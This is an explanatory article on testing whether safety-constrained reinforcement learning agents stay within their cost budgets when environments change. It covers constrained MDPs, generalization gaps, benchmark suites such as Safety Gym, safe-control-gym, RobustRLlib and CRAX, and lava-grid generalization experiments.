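# Testing whether safety-constrained reinforcement learning agents stay within their cost budgets in changed environments

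## Cost budgets and what it means to keep them elsewhere

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives a numerical reward for its actions and, over many attempts, learns to behave in ways that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, which counts unsafe events at each time step. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost within a set budget. Developers usually train the agent in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, and then want to use it in different conditions, such as on a real floor, with a heavier load or with a worse sensor. An agent that kept its budget in training may exceed it in those conditions, so a separate test is needed.

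### A robot with a budget of 25

Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), provides a simple example of a cost budget. A small wheeled robot drives to a goal, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. Circles on the floor mark hazard zones. The robot can drive through them without slowing down, but every time step it spends inside one adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget, written d, is 25, so the robot may spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazard zones, on average. The simulator scatters the zones afresh at the start of each episode, which stops the robot from memorising a single safe route.

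The shortest way to a goal may lead through a zone, so reducing cost can also reduce reward. Ray and colleagues measured this tradeoff on six tasks with this robot, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, as the baseline. A version of PPO with a cost constraint exceeded the budget by only 0.4% as much as plain PPO did, but it earned 37% as much reward.

The figure of 25 is a convention. In *CRAX*, a similar but much faster suite, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) still call a policy safe when its average episode cost stays below 25.

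### What the constraint covers

The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the available actions, a reward function, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a distribution of starting states. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost, and with π for the policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions), the problem is:

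maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward of an episode and J_c(π) its expected total cost. Many formal definitions, including the one in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), discount future costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. This matters when comparing budgets, because a robot that incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step accumulates 25 over 1,000 steps in a plain sum, but only about 2.5 with γ = 0.99. Both Safety Gym and CRAX report the plain sum.

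The training constraint limits expected cost, which is an average over where an episode starts, how the environment responds to each action, and which action the policy picks. The starting states and the responses come from the training environment's distributions. If the robot moves to a slicker floor, the responses follow different probabilities, so its expected cost there is a different quantity, which the training constraint does not limit. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such guarantees "distribution-dependent" for this reason.

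Three ways of enforcing the budget during training turn up again and again in published results:

- Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, and raise the weight of the penalty while the policy is over budget and lower it while the policy is under. (PPO-Lag is PPO with such a penalty; TRPO-Lag is the same idea on top of trust region policy optimization.)
- Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, looks at each update for the most rewarding policy that lies close to the current one and whose estimated cost is within d.
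- Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) set out in *CRPO*, takes a step towards more reward whenever the estimated cost is within d plus a small tolerance, and a step towards less cost otherwise.

These algorithms all estimate cost from episodes in the training environment, and they do not always stay within budget even there. In the Safety Gym experiments, CPO failed to fully satisfy the constraint on virtually every task, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. An evaluator who finds a policy over budget in a changed environment should therefore first check whether it was within budget in the training environment.

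### Settings and the gap between them

Write x for an environment setting, meaning one fixed choice of everything the evaluator can vary: the layout of the zones, the robot's mass, the friction of the floor, the noise on the sensors. In research on generalization the usual word is "context". Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require that it stay constant within an episode and change only between episodes. (They also abbreviate "contextual Markov decision process" as CMDP, which is a trap for anyone who reads both literatures.)

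Now let C(π, x) be the expected episode cost of policy π in setting x. In this notation, J_c(π) is the average of C(π, x) over the training settings. The cost generalization gap is then:

gap = average of C(π, x) over test settings − average of C(π, x) over training settings

Kirk and colleagues calculate the gap in reward by subtracting the test score from the training score. The gap in cost is the test cost minus the training cost, so a positive gap means the policy became less safe.

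The evaluator has to decide what to include in x and what to leave to chance. For example, if the simulator places hazard zones at random in every test episode, C(π, x) averages over layouts, which can hide the cost of a layout in which every goal lies behind a hazard. If the evaluator includes the layout in x, that layout gets its own cost. Either choice is reasonable, but the same policy can pass one test and fail the other.

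The gap between training and test cost does not show whether a policy is within budget. A policy that costs 60 per episode in both training and test has a gap of zero but is far over budget, while one that goes from 10 to 20 has a gap of 10 and stays within budget. The test settings may also be easier than the training ones, in which case a small or negative gap is weak evidence about the policy. Kirk and colleagues make the corresponding points about reward and recommend using the gap to supplement test performance, never to replace it. The case is stronger for cost because a budget is an absolute limit, and only the absolute test cost can be compared with it.

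### Three promises

"The robot keeps its budget elsewhere" can mean at least three things, and a test of one is not a test of the others.

The weakest promise is that the mean of C(π, x) across the test settings is at most d. Suppose the robot's cost per episode was 24 in training, and an evaluator then tests it on four floors, where its cost is 14, 20, 24 and 38. The mean is still 24, so the promise holds and the gap is zero, but the robot is 52% over budget on one floor.

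A promise about each setting requires C(π, x) ≤ d for every x in the test set, so the fourth floor breaks it. A buyer with only one floor cares about this version. Limits on the worst cases, such as on the mean cost over the worst 10% of settings, are stricter than the average promise but weaker than this one. The literature on robust reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction for reward. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveys some formulations that maximise reward in the worst environment of a set, and others that produce less cautious policies by using information about how likely the environments are.

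*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the agent within budget in each setting. It enforces the constraints jointly across a finite number of sampled versions of the dynamics, as a practical stand-in for the worst case over all possible dynamics. By contrast, if an algorithm trains across many random settings and pools their costs into a single estimate, it constrains only the average cost. The agent can then exceed the budget in one setting if its costs are low enough in others.

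The strongest guarantee is that the total cost stays within d every time the robot runs, in every setting. A limit on expected cost is weaker, because a policy that costs 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 110 in the other still has an expected cost of 20. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the expected-cost constraint and the constraint that must hold with probability 1 as separate problems with separate algorithms. Policies trained under the stricter constraint are usually safer and usually earn less reward.

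A limit on average cost also limits the cost of single episodes, but only loosely. Since cost is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a policy with an expected cost of 25 can run up 250 or more in at most one episode in ten. The survey by Wachi and colleagues contains a related bound, which says that the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is no greater than the expected number of steps in unsafe states. A budget of 0.05 would therefore guarantee that at least 95% of episodes are free of any hazard, but a budget of 25 puts no limit on this probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that a suitable cost function can make an expected-cost constraint imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

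Evaluations do not always test the constraint as defined. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint so that it must hold from every starting state, and then score each final policy by its mean cost over 128 episodes. The mean is reasonable to report, but it estimates average cost, so a policy can keep its mean within budget while exceeding the budget from some starting states.

### Why the policy has to stay frozen

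To test whether a trained policy keeps its budget in a new setting, the evaluator must switch off learning, run the policy in the test settings and record the costs. Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot evaluation, and they exclude further training in the test environments and the use of any data from them.

Freezing a policy means that the evaluator allows no change to its parameters, but the robot can still behave differently in different environments. For example, a policy with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, may detect within an episode that the robot's wheels are slipping and slow it down. This is allowed because the response is already part of the trained policy.

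Suppose instead that the robot keeps training on the slick floor, and its cost per episode falls from 60 in the first episode there to 20 by the fiftieth. Its measured cost in the new setting now depends on when the evaluator starts counting. The number mixes how safe the policy was on arrival, how fast the algorithm learns and how much damage it does while learning. A separate line of work studies these things. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), for example, covers agents that keep learning as tasks change abruptly, and focuses on how to stop them forgetting what they learned before.

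The frozen case matters for practical reasons. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) points out that deploying an agent early, while it still has to learn, may be unsafe, and that learning on the spot may take too many resources. Kwon and colleagues add that methods which adapt to new tasks often need a lot of interaction and may violate the constraint while they adapt. If someone has verified or audited a policy, the findings may no longer hold after an update. Even an agent that will eventually adapt has to rely on its original policy in its first episodes.

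### Why cost fails before reward does

A policy can go over budget in a new setting while its reward barely moves. The main reason is that training leaves little slack.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the optimal policy's expected cost exactly equals the budget when a problem is "tempting". A problem is tempting if some policy that breaks the budget earns more reward than the best policy that keeps it. The proof allows policies an extra on-off switch, which can work like a coin toss that decides how the robot drives. Suppose the best policy within budget cost only 20, and a reckless one cost 60 and earned more. If the robot tossed a biased coin before each episode and drove recklessly one time in eight, its expected cost would be 7/8 × 20 + 1/8 × 60 = 25, still within budget, and its expected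 reward would be higher. The policy that cost 20 therefore could not have been the best one within budget.

Real training does not reach the exact optimum, and a trained policy may end up well below the cost limit or somewhat above it. But the algorithms also push policies that are under the limit towards it. A Lagrangian method relaxes its penalty while the policy is under budget, and CRPO keeps taking reward steps as long as the estimated cost is within the limit. A robot with a cost of 15 and a limit of 25 therefore tends to drift up towards 25 if incurring more cost earns it more reward. If the most rewarding policy is within the limit anyway, this pressure does not exist and the argument does not apply.

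Suppose a robot finishes training with a cost of 24 and a reward of 20, then moves to a floor where both get 5% worse. Its reward falls to 19, which hardly anyone would notice, but its cost rises to 25.2, which puts it over budget. The increase amounts to 1.2 extra steps inside a hazard zone out of 1,000. This could happen if the robot has learned to turn just short of a zone's edge and, with slightly less grip, slides over it. Since the zones don't obstruct the robot, it reaches the goal about as fast as before, and a test that recorded only reward would not detect the failure.

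This can happen even when cost is no more sensitive to change than reward. In the example, both got worse by 5%, but only cost has a threshold, and the policy was already close to it. If two policies respond identically to a slick floor, one can exceed the budget while the other stays within it because the first began at a cost of 24 and the second at 18, so evaluators should report the cost in training alongside the cost in the test. A developer can also leave room in advance by training to a tighter budget. A policy with a cost of 15 can absorb a rise of two thirds before it reaches 25, but it gives up some reward in every episode, including those in which nothing has changed.

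## Choosing a benchmark suite by what it can vary

To measure a policy's cost in a changed environment, an evaluator needs a simulator whose conditions they can change. Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning use a benchmark suite, a collection of ready-made simulated tasks, which in this field output a cost alongside the reward. The best-known of these suites were originally built to compare training algorithms. By default they test a policy under the conditions in which it trained, and evaluators have to set up any other conditions themselves. Another group of suites comes from research on robust reinforcement learning, which aims for agents that still perform well under disturbance. These suites make it easy to change a robot's mass or add noise to its sensors, but most of their tasks have no cost, so there is no budget to test.

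### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym varies its environments mainly by redrawing the layout for every episode. The layouts come from a continuous distribution with few restrictions, so an agent practically never meets the same one twice. Ray and colleagues wanted this variation because agents could do well on the popular benchmarks of the time, such as the Atari games, with little or no generalization.

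The suite combines three robots, three tasks and three densities of unsafe elements into 27 environments. Point is a simple robot that turns and drives on a flat floor, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot travels to goals, presses the right button among several, or pushes a box to a goal. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and serves for debugging, Level 1 has some, and Level 2 is dense with them. The unsafe elements include hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator outputs a cost for each kind of unsafe element and a combined cost, but the user has to choose the budget.

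Safety Gym users define an environment in a configuration dictionary, which sets the robot, the task, the constraints, the sensors and the areas where each kind of object may appear. The placement areas make Safety Gym well suited to layout tests. An evaluator could keep the hazards in the left half of the arena during training and move them to the right half for the test, without changing the simulator's code. Safety Gym doesn't include such a split, so the evaluator would have to define it.

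Mass and friction take more work to vary because Safety Gym loads them from the robot's XML file, which is written for the physics engine MuJoCo. To test a heavier robot, the evaluator copies the file, changes the mass and puts the new file's path in the configuration. Testing twenty masses requires twenty such files, or a script that writes them.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite after the library that connected it to MuJoCo lost support. They kept the three robots and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". Goal, Button and Push are still there, along with three more families of tasks:

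- In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving around a circle and incurs a cost when it crosses a wall that cuts off part of the circle.
- In Run, it crosses the map, starting in a random direction.
- In Velocity, a legged robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost when it goes too fast.

Velocity tasks are popular, but they have no objects to rearrange, so they can't be used to test new layouts. Vision-only tasks give the agent camera images, with or without depth, instead of a list of sensor readings.

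According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, each simulation step returns the cost as a separate value alongside the reward. Safety Gym returns it inside a dictionary of extra information, so an evaluation script needs a small change when it moves from one suite to the other. Ji and colleagues estimate that a custom environment takes about 100 lines of code, though changing a mass or friction value still requires editing the MuJoCo model. They also retuned the Point and Car models to stop them from oscillating, so Point in Safety-Gymnasium differs slightly from Point in Safety Gym. A cost measured in Safety Gym is therefore a poor baseline for a test in Safety-Gymnasium.

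The standard tasks add no noise to the sensors and no disturbance to the motors, so researchers who want either add it themselves. For example, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight of the velocity tasks with an added adversary that tries to make the agent violate its constraint. If another group writes a different adversary for the same tasks, the two sets of costs aren't directly comparable.

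Safety-Gymnasium remains in regular use. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026) has results on it and on two alternatives, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. Bullet-Safety-Gym is a similar suite with shorter episodes and a drone among its robots. MetaDrive is a driving simulator whose nine tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. An evaluator could use these tasks unchanged, for example by training a policy in sparse traffic and testing it in dense traffic.

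### Simple machines with many disturbances

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) takes nearly the opposite approach, with very simple machines and many ways to disturb them. The machines are a cart that has to balance a pole, a quadrotor drone that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path, such as a circle or a figure of eight. The tasks contain no obstacles, so there are no layouts to vary.

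The constraints are inequalities. With s_i for the machine's state at time step i and u_i for the input that the controller sends to it, each constraint j has the form:

c_j(s_i, u_i) ≤ 0 at every time step i

For the cart, c_j might be the pole's angle minus the largest angle allowed, or the force on the cart minus the most that the motor can safely deliver. A single step with c_j above zero violates the constraint, which makes it stricter than a cost budget. To test a budget in this suite, the evaluator can assign a cost of 1 to every step in which any c_j is above zero and add up the costs over the episode. A budget of zero is then equivalent to the original constraints.

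Almost everything else about the machines can vary. The simulator can randomize the initial state and the inertial parameters, which are the masses of the cart and the pole, the pole's length, and the drone's mass and moment of inertia. It can also disturb the input sent to the motors or the measurements that come back. The disturbance can be white noise, which is a new random error at every step; a step disturbance, which is an offset that starts and stays; or an impulse, which is a brief kick. The user can also apply outside forces that imitate wind, or let a second agent choose the forces. These settings all go into one configuration file, so another laboratory can run the same test.

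Because the machines are simple, an evaluator can work out beforehand what a change should do. The drone that only moves up and down obeys

vertical acceleration = T/m − g

where T is its thrust, m its mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A thrust of T = mg makes it hover. If the drone becomes 10% heavier and the thrust stays the same, it accelerates downward at g × (1 − 1/1.1), or about 0.9 metres per second squared, and falls about 45 cm in the first second. If a constraint forbids it to sink more than 30 cm, the policy has about 0.8 seconds to correct. The same sum is a check on the set-up. If the evaluator sends the old hovering thrust to the heavier drone and it does not fall at this rate, the configuration file has not changed the mass.

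The results are also limited by the simplicity of the tasks, since a policy's success at balancing a pole despite noise and sudden pushes is weak evidence that a robot would stay safe in a cluttered room.

### Suites built for robustness

The Real-World RL Suite, released by Google researchers in 2020, offers a similar range of variation for more complicated bodies, including a humanoid. According to the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, it can randomise initial states and inertial parameters, disturb states, inputs and rewards, and check constraints on the state. It does not follow the Gym interface that most reinforcement learning libraries expect, so the evaluator may need to write an adapter.

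Robust-Gymnasium is larger, with over sixty tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) organises the variation into three "disruptors", which act on the agent's observations, its actions and its environment. Each can be random or adversarial. The environment disruptor can change the robot's body, for instance by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or its surroundings, by adding wind or moving a table. The user decides whether a disruptor acts at every step or only occasionally, and whether it acts during training or only in the test. The choice of tasks is much narrower for testing a cost budget, because only the nine in the "Safety MuJoCo" set come with safety constraints, such as limits on speed or on falling, and not every task works with every disruptor.

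The published results on constrained algorithms from this suite show how well the algorithms learn under disturbance. Gu and colleagues tested two such algorithms, one of them CRPO, using in-training evaluation, in which the disruptor acts during training as well as during the test. To find out whether a frozen policy stays within its budget under a disturbance absent from its training, an evaluator has to use post-training evaluation, in which the disruptor acts only during the test.

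*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest suite of this kind. It covers disturbances to observations, actions, physics, and rewards or costs, as well as delays and changes in appearance or in the position of goals. A short specification defines each test setting by where the disturbance acts, what it changes and how, its strength, how often the simulator redraws its value, and the random seed. The settings come in four levels of strength. For several walking robots, these put gravity 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% above or below normal. The evaluation procedure is close to what a test of a cost budget requires. After training, every policy is frozen and runs on the same grid of settings, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per setting.

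However, Chen and colleagues measure only reward in most of their 273 experimental settings. They compare cost with a budget on one task, in which a robot arm opens a drawer and incurs a cost related to its joint limits. Under conditions outside the training range, two methods both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. One of them, SPiDR, penalises uncertain safety outcomes during training, and it stayed within budget in 84% of episodes. The other uses domain randomization (training across many randomly drawn simulator settings) and never stayed within budget. Without a cost measure, the two methods would have scored the same. However, the second method has no cost constraint in training, so it may well have been over budget before conditions changed. The only other robot with a safety score is a humanoid, scored by the share of episodes in which it survives delayed actions for 20 seconds.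 This score is useful, but it doesn't test whether the robot stays within a cost budget.

Both Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib can corrupt the feedback signal as well. That makes sense in training, when the algorithm learns from the signal. A frozen policy usually ignores it, so corrupting the cost in a test leaves the robot's behaviour as it was and only spoils the measurement. An evaluator should record the true cost. (Policies trained with the Sauté method are an exception, because they receive a running account of the remaining budget as an input.)

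### What "generalized" can mean

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses "Generalized", the G in its name, to mean breadth rather than testing on unseen settings. The suite has eight ready-made robots (including a drone and an arm), seven kinds of task and eight kinds of safety constraint. An algorithm generalizes in this sense if it works on many combinations of robot, task and constraint when it trains on each one.

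If TRPO-Lag learns to keep its budget with all eight robots, that result helps someone choose an algorithm for a ninth. But each of the eight policies is tested only in the environment where it trained, so the result does not show what any of them would do on a slicker floor. To tell whether a benchmark measures generalization by algorithms or by policies, it is enough to check whether it runs a single frozen policy in settings absent from that policy's training.

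GUARD grew out of Safety Gym and also defines its robots in MuJoCo files, so changing a mass takes the same editing.

### Difficulty levels as test settings

Several suites have difficulty levels that could serve as a ready-made test, in which a policy is trained on Level 1, frozen, and run on Levels 2 and 3. Whether this makes sense depends on what the levels change.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, and every episode starts from a random configuration. The user can adjust the budget or choose hard-constraint versions, in which any violation has immediate consequences. In one task, the agent jumps between platforms above lava. The platforms stand still at Level 1, periodically change their arrangement at Level 2, and also sway at Level 3. The levels are a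 fair test for a frozen policy because the aim and the danger stay the same while the surroundings get harder.

Another HASARD task is less suitable. The agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs a cost when it overloads itself. At Level 2 it has to jump onto raised surfaces, which it did not need to do at Level 1. A frozen policy might therefore collect hardly any weapons, and its cost would stay low because it carried too few to overload itself.

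CRAX, the fast suite from June 2026, has eight tasks with three levels each, and specifies exact settings for every level. Some settings change the surroundings. A robot arm has to avoid 4, 7 or 10 hazards, and a walking robot crosses a path on which the largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 metres to 4 and then 2. Others change the safety rule. The ant robot's speed limit drops from 2.62 metres per second at Level 1 to 1.31 at Level 3, and a humanoid has to keep its centre of mass below 1.30 metres at Level 1 and below 1.00 at Level 3. The ant observes its own joints and contacts but not the speed limit. A frozen policy that runs at 2.5 metres per second is therefore safe at Level 1 and breaks the limit almost constantly at Level 3, even though its surroundings are the same. This failure doesn't measure robustness, because the policy had no way to know the new rule.

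CRAX's main attraction is speed, because it runs thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. On the same hardware, Tomilin and colleagues found that Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 simulation steps per second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 with a humanoid and around a million with two simpler robots. (With only a few simulations in parallel, Safety-Gymnasium was faster.)

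This difference in speed makes a large difference to how much an evaluator can test. A grid of ten masses, ten friction values and ten noise levels has 1,000 settings. With 100 episodes of 1,000 steps in each, the test takes 100 million steps. At a million steps per second, it finishes in under two minutes. At 20,000 it takes about 83 minutes, and at 3,000 over nine hours. If the evaluator repeats the test for policies from ten training runs, the totals are about 17 minutes, 14 hours and almost four days. The evaluator would have to build this grid, though, since CRAX's levels don't change masses, friction or sensors.

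CRAX also calculates costs differently from Safety Gym. In its version of the goal task, zones that the robot can enter have a cost that rises as the robot gets closer to the centre. The usual budget of 25 allows 25 steps in a hazard zone in Safety Gym, but in CRAX the number of steps depends on how close the robot gets to the centre. Tomilin and colleagues also deliberately made the tasks harder, and they warn that absolute scores are not comparable with those from Safety-Gymnasium.

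### Which suite for which question

The table compares the suites as released. "None by default" means the standard tasks don't include the variation, though an evaluator can add it.

| Suite | Layout | Physical parameters | Action disturbance | Observation noise | Form of the constraint | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | New at every reset; user sets placement areas | Edit the robot's model file | None by default | None by default | Cost per unsafe step; user sets the budget | No |
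| Safety-Gymnasium | As in Safety Gym for Goal, Button and Push | Edit the robot's model | None by default | None by default | Cost per unsafe step, including speed limits | No |
| safe-control-gym | No obstacles; random initial state | Random masses, lengths and inertia | White noise, step or impulse | White noise, step or impulse | Inequality on state and input at every step | No |
| Real-World RL Suite | Random initial state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Constraint on the state | No |
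| Robust-Gymnasium | Object positions in some tasks | Yes | Random or adversarial | Random or adversarial | Safety constraints in nine tasks | No, but a test-only mode |
| RobustRLlib | Moved goals and objects | Yes, at four strengths | Noise, opposition, delay | Noise, bias, attack, delay | Cost budget, reported for one task | Common grid of changed settings |
| GUARD | User can configure tasks | Edit the robot's model file | None by default | None by default | Eight kinds of safety constraint | No |
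| HASARD | Random start; changes by level | A few, by level | None by default | None by default | Cost budget or hard constraint | No |
| CRAX | Random hazards; changes by level | Same at every level | None by default | None by default | Cost budget, 25 unless changed | No |

An empty entry matters less in the observation and action columns than in the columns for layout, physics and constraint form. Observations and actions pass between the policy and the simulator, so an evaluator can add noise or a delay to them in almost any suite with a few lines of code. Layouts and physics are part of the simulator, and the form of the constraint is part of the task, so evaluators should choose a suite by which of these three it can vary.

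Safety-Gymnasium is the natural first choice for testing agents in new layouts, because users can set where objects appear and compare their results with many published ones. CRAX is better when the test needs thousands of layouts and comparison with older scores does not matter.

The safe-control-gym suite gives the clearest results for changed masses and other physical parameters, because one file controls everything and the expected effect is often easy to calculate. It is also the best starting point for testing disturbances and sensor noise. To run the same tests on a walking robot, an evaluator can use the constrained tasks in Robust-Gymnasium with the disruptor switched on only for the test, or edit the models in Safety-Gymnasium. RobustRLlib is the most convenient for testing delays and several disturbances at once, though the evaluator has to add a cost to any task that lacks one.

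For an agent that relies on a camera, HASARD has more varied tasks than Safety-Gymnasium, but its physics is crude. Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks have realistic physics but much simpler scenes.

The choice of task within a suite also matters, because the test is informative only if the budget restricts the agent. In two of CRAX's Level 1 tasks, even plain PPO, which ignores cost, ends up within budget. If a constrained policy stays within budget on those tasks after a change of setting, that is only weak evidence of robustness.

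Some benchmarks, mostly specialised ones, come with separate training and test settings. In SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco, which *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, goals and obstacles lie mostly near the centre of the arena in training and mostly near its edges in the test. The diabetes simulator of Kwon and colleagues includes tests on patients absent from training. In the general-purpose suites, except for RobustRLlib's grid, the evaluator has to decide which settings to use for training and which to hold back.

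## Separating training from test environments, and testing new layouts

Ray and colleagues randomised Safety Gym's layouts to make agents generalize. Unlike CoinRun, an earlier video game for studying generalization, Safety Gym does not have separate training and test sets. Ray and colleagues left that division to users, and noted that the standard environments allow many natural ways to do it.

### Endless layouts and fixed sets

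When every training episode uses a fresh layout, a policy needs a way of driving that works on most of the layouts the simulator can produce. The cost recorded at the end of training is already a cost on new layouts, so it should stay about the same if an evaluator freezes the policy and draws 500 more layouts from the same distribution. A cost generalization gap near zero is a result of this design and does not measure how the policy would perform on a different distribution.

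Now suppose that a developer has the floor plans of 50 warehouses and trains only on those. The training cost is then an average over N = 50 fixed layouts:

training cost = [C(π, x₁) + C(π, x₂) + … + C(π, x_N)] / N

This average probably underestimates the cost of policy π in other warehouses of the same kind, because the algorithm adjusted π until the average was within budget. The estimate would be unbiased if someone had chosen π without using these layouts. The policy may have memorised a safe route for each of the 50 training warehouses, and may drive through a hazard zone in the 51st. Testing it on new warehouses of the same kind reveals such memorisation.

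With a fixed training set, the evaluator can also measure how the gap depends on N by training separate policies on 10, 100 and 1,000 layouts and testing them all on the same held-out ones. A small N is realistic when somebody has to survey or build each training environment. The diabetes controllers discussed later train on a single patient, so their N is 1.

### Four kinds of new environment

A held-out layout can differ from the training layouts in several ways. In the table's examples, the hazard robot trained on layouts with 6, 7, 9 or 10 zones scattered at random.

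| Kind of test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the training distribution | New random positions for 6, 7, 9 or 10 zones | The policy did not just memorise its training layouts |
| Unseen values inside the training range | 8 scattered zones | The policy copes with values between those it trained on |
| Values outside the training range | 14 scattered zones | The policy has some margin, at least up to 14 |
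| Structural change | 8 zones in a row across the floor, with one gap | The policy copes with this arrangement as well |

Researchers sometimes present tests inside the training range as stronger evidence than they are. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot trained with goals on the black squares of a chessboard and tested with goals on the white squares. Every test goal is new, but each lies between training goals, so the robot can reach it by blending what it has already learned.

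When layouts differ in several variables, a test layout can fall outside the training distribution even if each variable stays within its training range. If the robot trained on layouts with either many small zones or a few large ones, a layout with many large zones is new, even though the robot has seen that many zones and zones of that size before. Evaluators should therefore check whether combinations of values appeared in training, as well as single values.

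It is best to test several values outside the range and find where the cost crosses the budget. Staying within budget with 14 zones is only weak evidence that a policy would do so with 20. If a policy exceeds the budget, it may have failed to generalize, or the extra zones may have made the task too hard. To help tell which, the evaluator can train a second policy directly on layouts with 14 zones. If that policy stays within budget and still earns a good reward, the first one failed to generalize. If it can't do both, the layouts may be too crowded for this budget.

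Structural changes have no natural scale, so passing a test on one is weak evidence that an agent will pass on another. Safety Gym's difficulty levels can serve as a structural test, but in the Goal task they also change the safety rule, as some of CRAX's levels do. Hitting a vase has no cost on Level 1 but does on Level 2, so part of a Level 1 policy's extra cost on Level 2 comes from vases it was never trained to avoid. The Button task avoids this problem because both levels have the same kinds of danger, and Level 2 has more of them. For the Goal task, an evaluator can add hazard zones through the configuration and leave the vases unchanged.

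### Lava in small grids

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment that used fixed training sets and counted how often agents made fatal mistakes in environments they had not seen.

Each environment was a 5×5 grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on the lava, and either event ended the episode. If neither happened within 50 steps, the episode ended with a reward of 0. In one version the agent saw the whole grid, while in the other it had a 3×3 view and uncovered the map as it moved. All environments had the same rules and differed only in their starting arrangement.

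Kenton and colleagues drew the training and test grids from the same distribution and allowed no learning during the test. They also kept any grid from appearing in both sets, which requires care because there are so few possible grids. If all 25 cells are open, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place the agent, the lava and the goal, so two independent samples of 1,000 grids would have about 70 in common.

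They recorded the share of test grids that each agent solved and, separately, the share in which it stepped on the lava, which they called a catastrophe. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure. With only a success rate, an agent that wandered about harmlessly would have scored the same as one that walked into the lava. (The catastrophe rate equals the expected cost if stepping on lava costs 1.)

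The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict the future reward of each action. The agent then picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues trained each agent until its performance levelled off, and repeated this with nine random seeds. They found that agents could perform perfectly on their training grids and still fail dangerously on new ones. Even with 1,000 training grids, standard DQN agents walked into lava in the test. A much larger training set may solve the problem, since earlier work they cite reached perfect generalization on similar grids with 10,000 training environments.

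Two modifications significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. One was an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. The agent chose its action using the average of their predictions, which helps when the networks make different mistakes. In one test grid, for example, one network would have moved the agent left into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move.

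The other modification was a blocker, a classifier that learned from the agent's training history which actions lead immediately to a catastrophe. During the test, it blocked any action it rated too dangerous, and the agent tried its next choice. With more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker solved fewer test grids than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker also blocked safe moves.

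The same ideas helped much less in CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps from the left of a level to a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of four training sets, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They combined each group of five by majority vote or by averaging. Neither ensemble was significantly better than a single agent at avoiding lava or reaching the coin, though both had a slight advantage with 10 training levels.

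Kenton and colleagues suspect that the reason is the delay between a wrong move and the catastrophe. In the grid, the catastrophe comes one step later, but in CoinRun the agent jumps, cannot change course enough to escape, and lands in the lava after several steps. The reward schemes may also have contributed. A CoinRun agent received −5 both for falling into lava and for running out of time, so it had little reason to prefer the harmless failure, whereas in the grid the penalty for lava was larger than the penalty for running out of time.

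The CoinRun ensemble was still useful as a warning system. With 10 training levels, disagreement among the five agents' estimates of future reward helped predict whether the agent would fall into lava on the next step, so that it could call for human help. Disagreement was less helpful for predicting falls over the next ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

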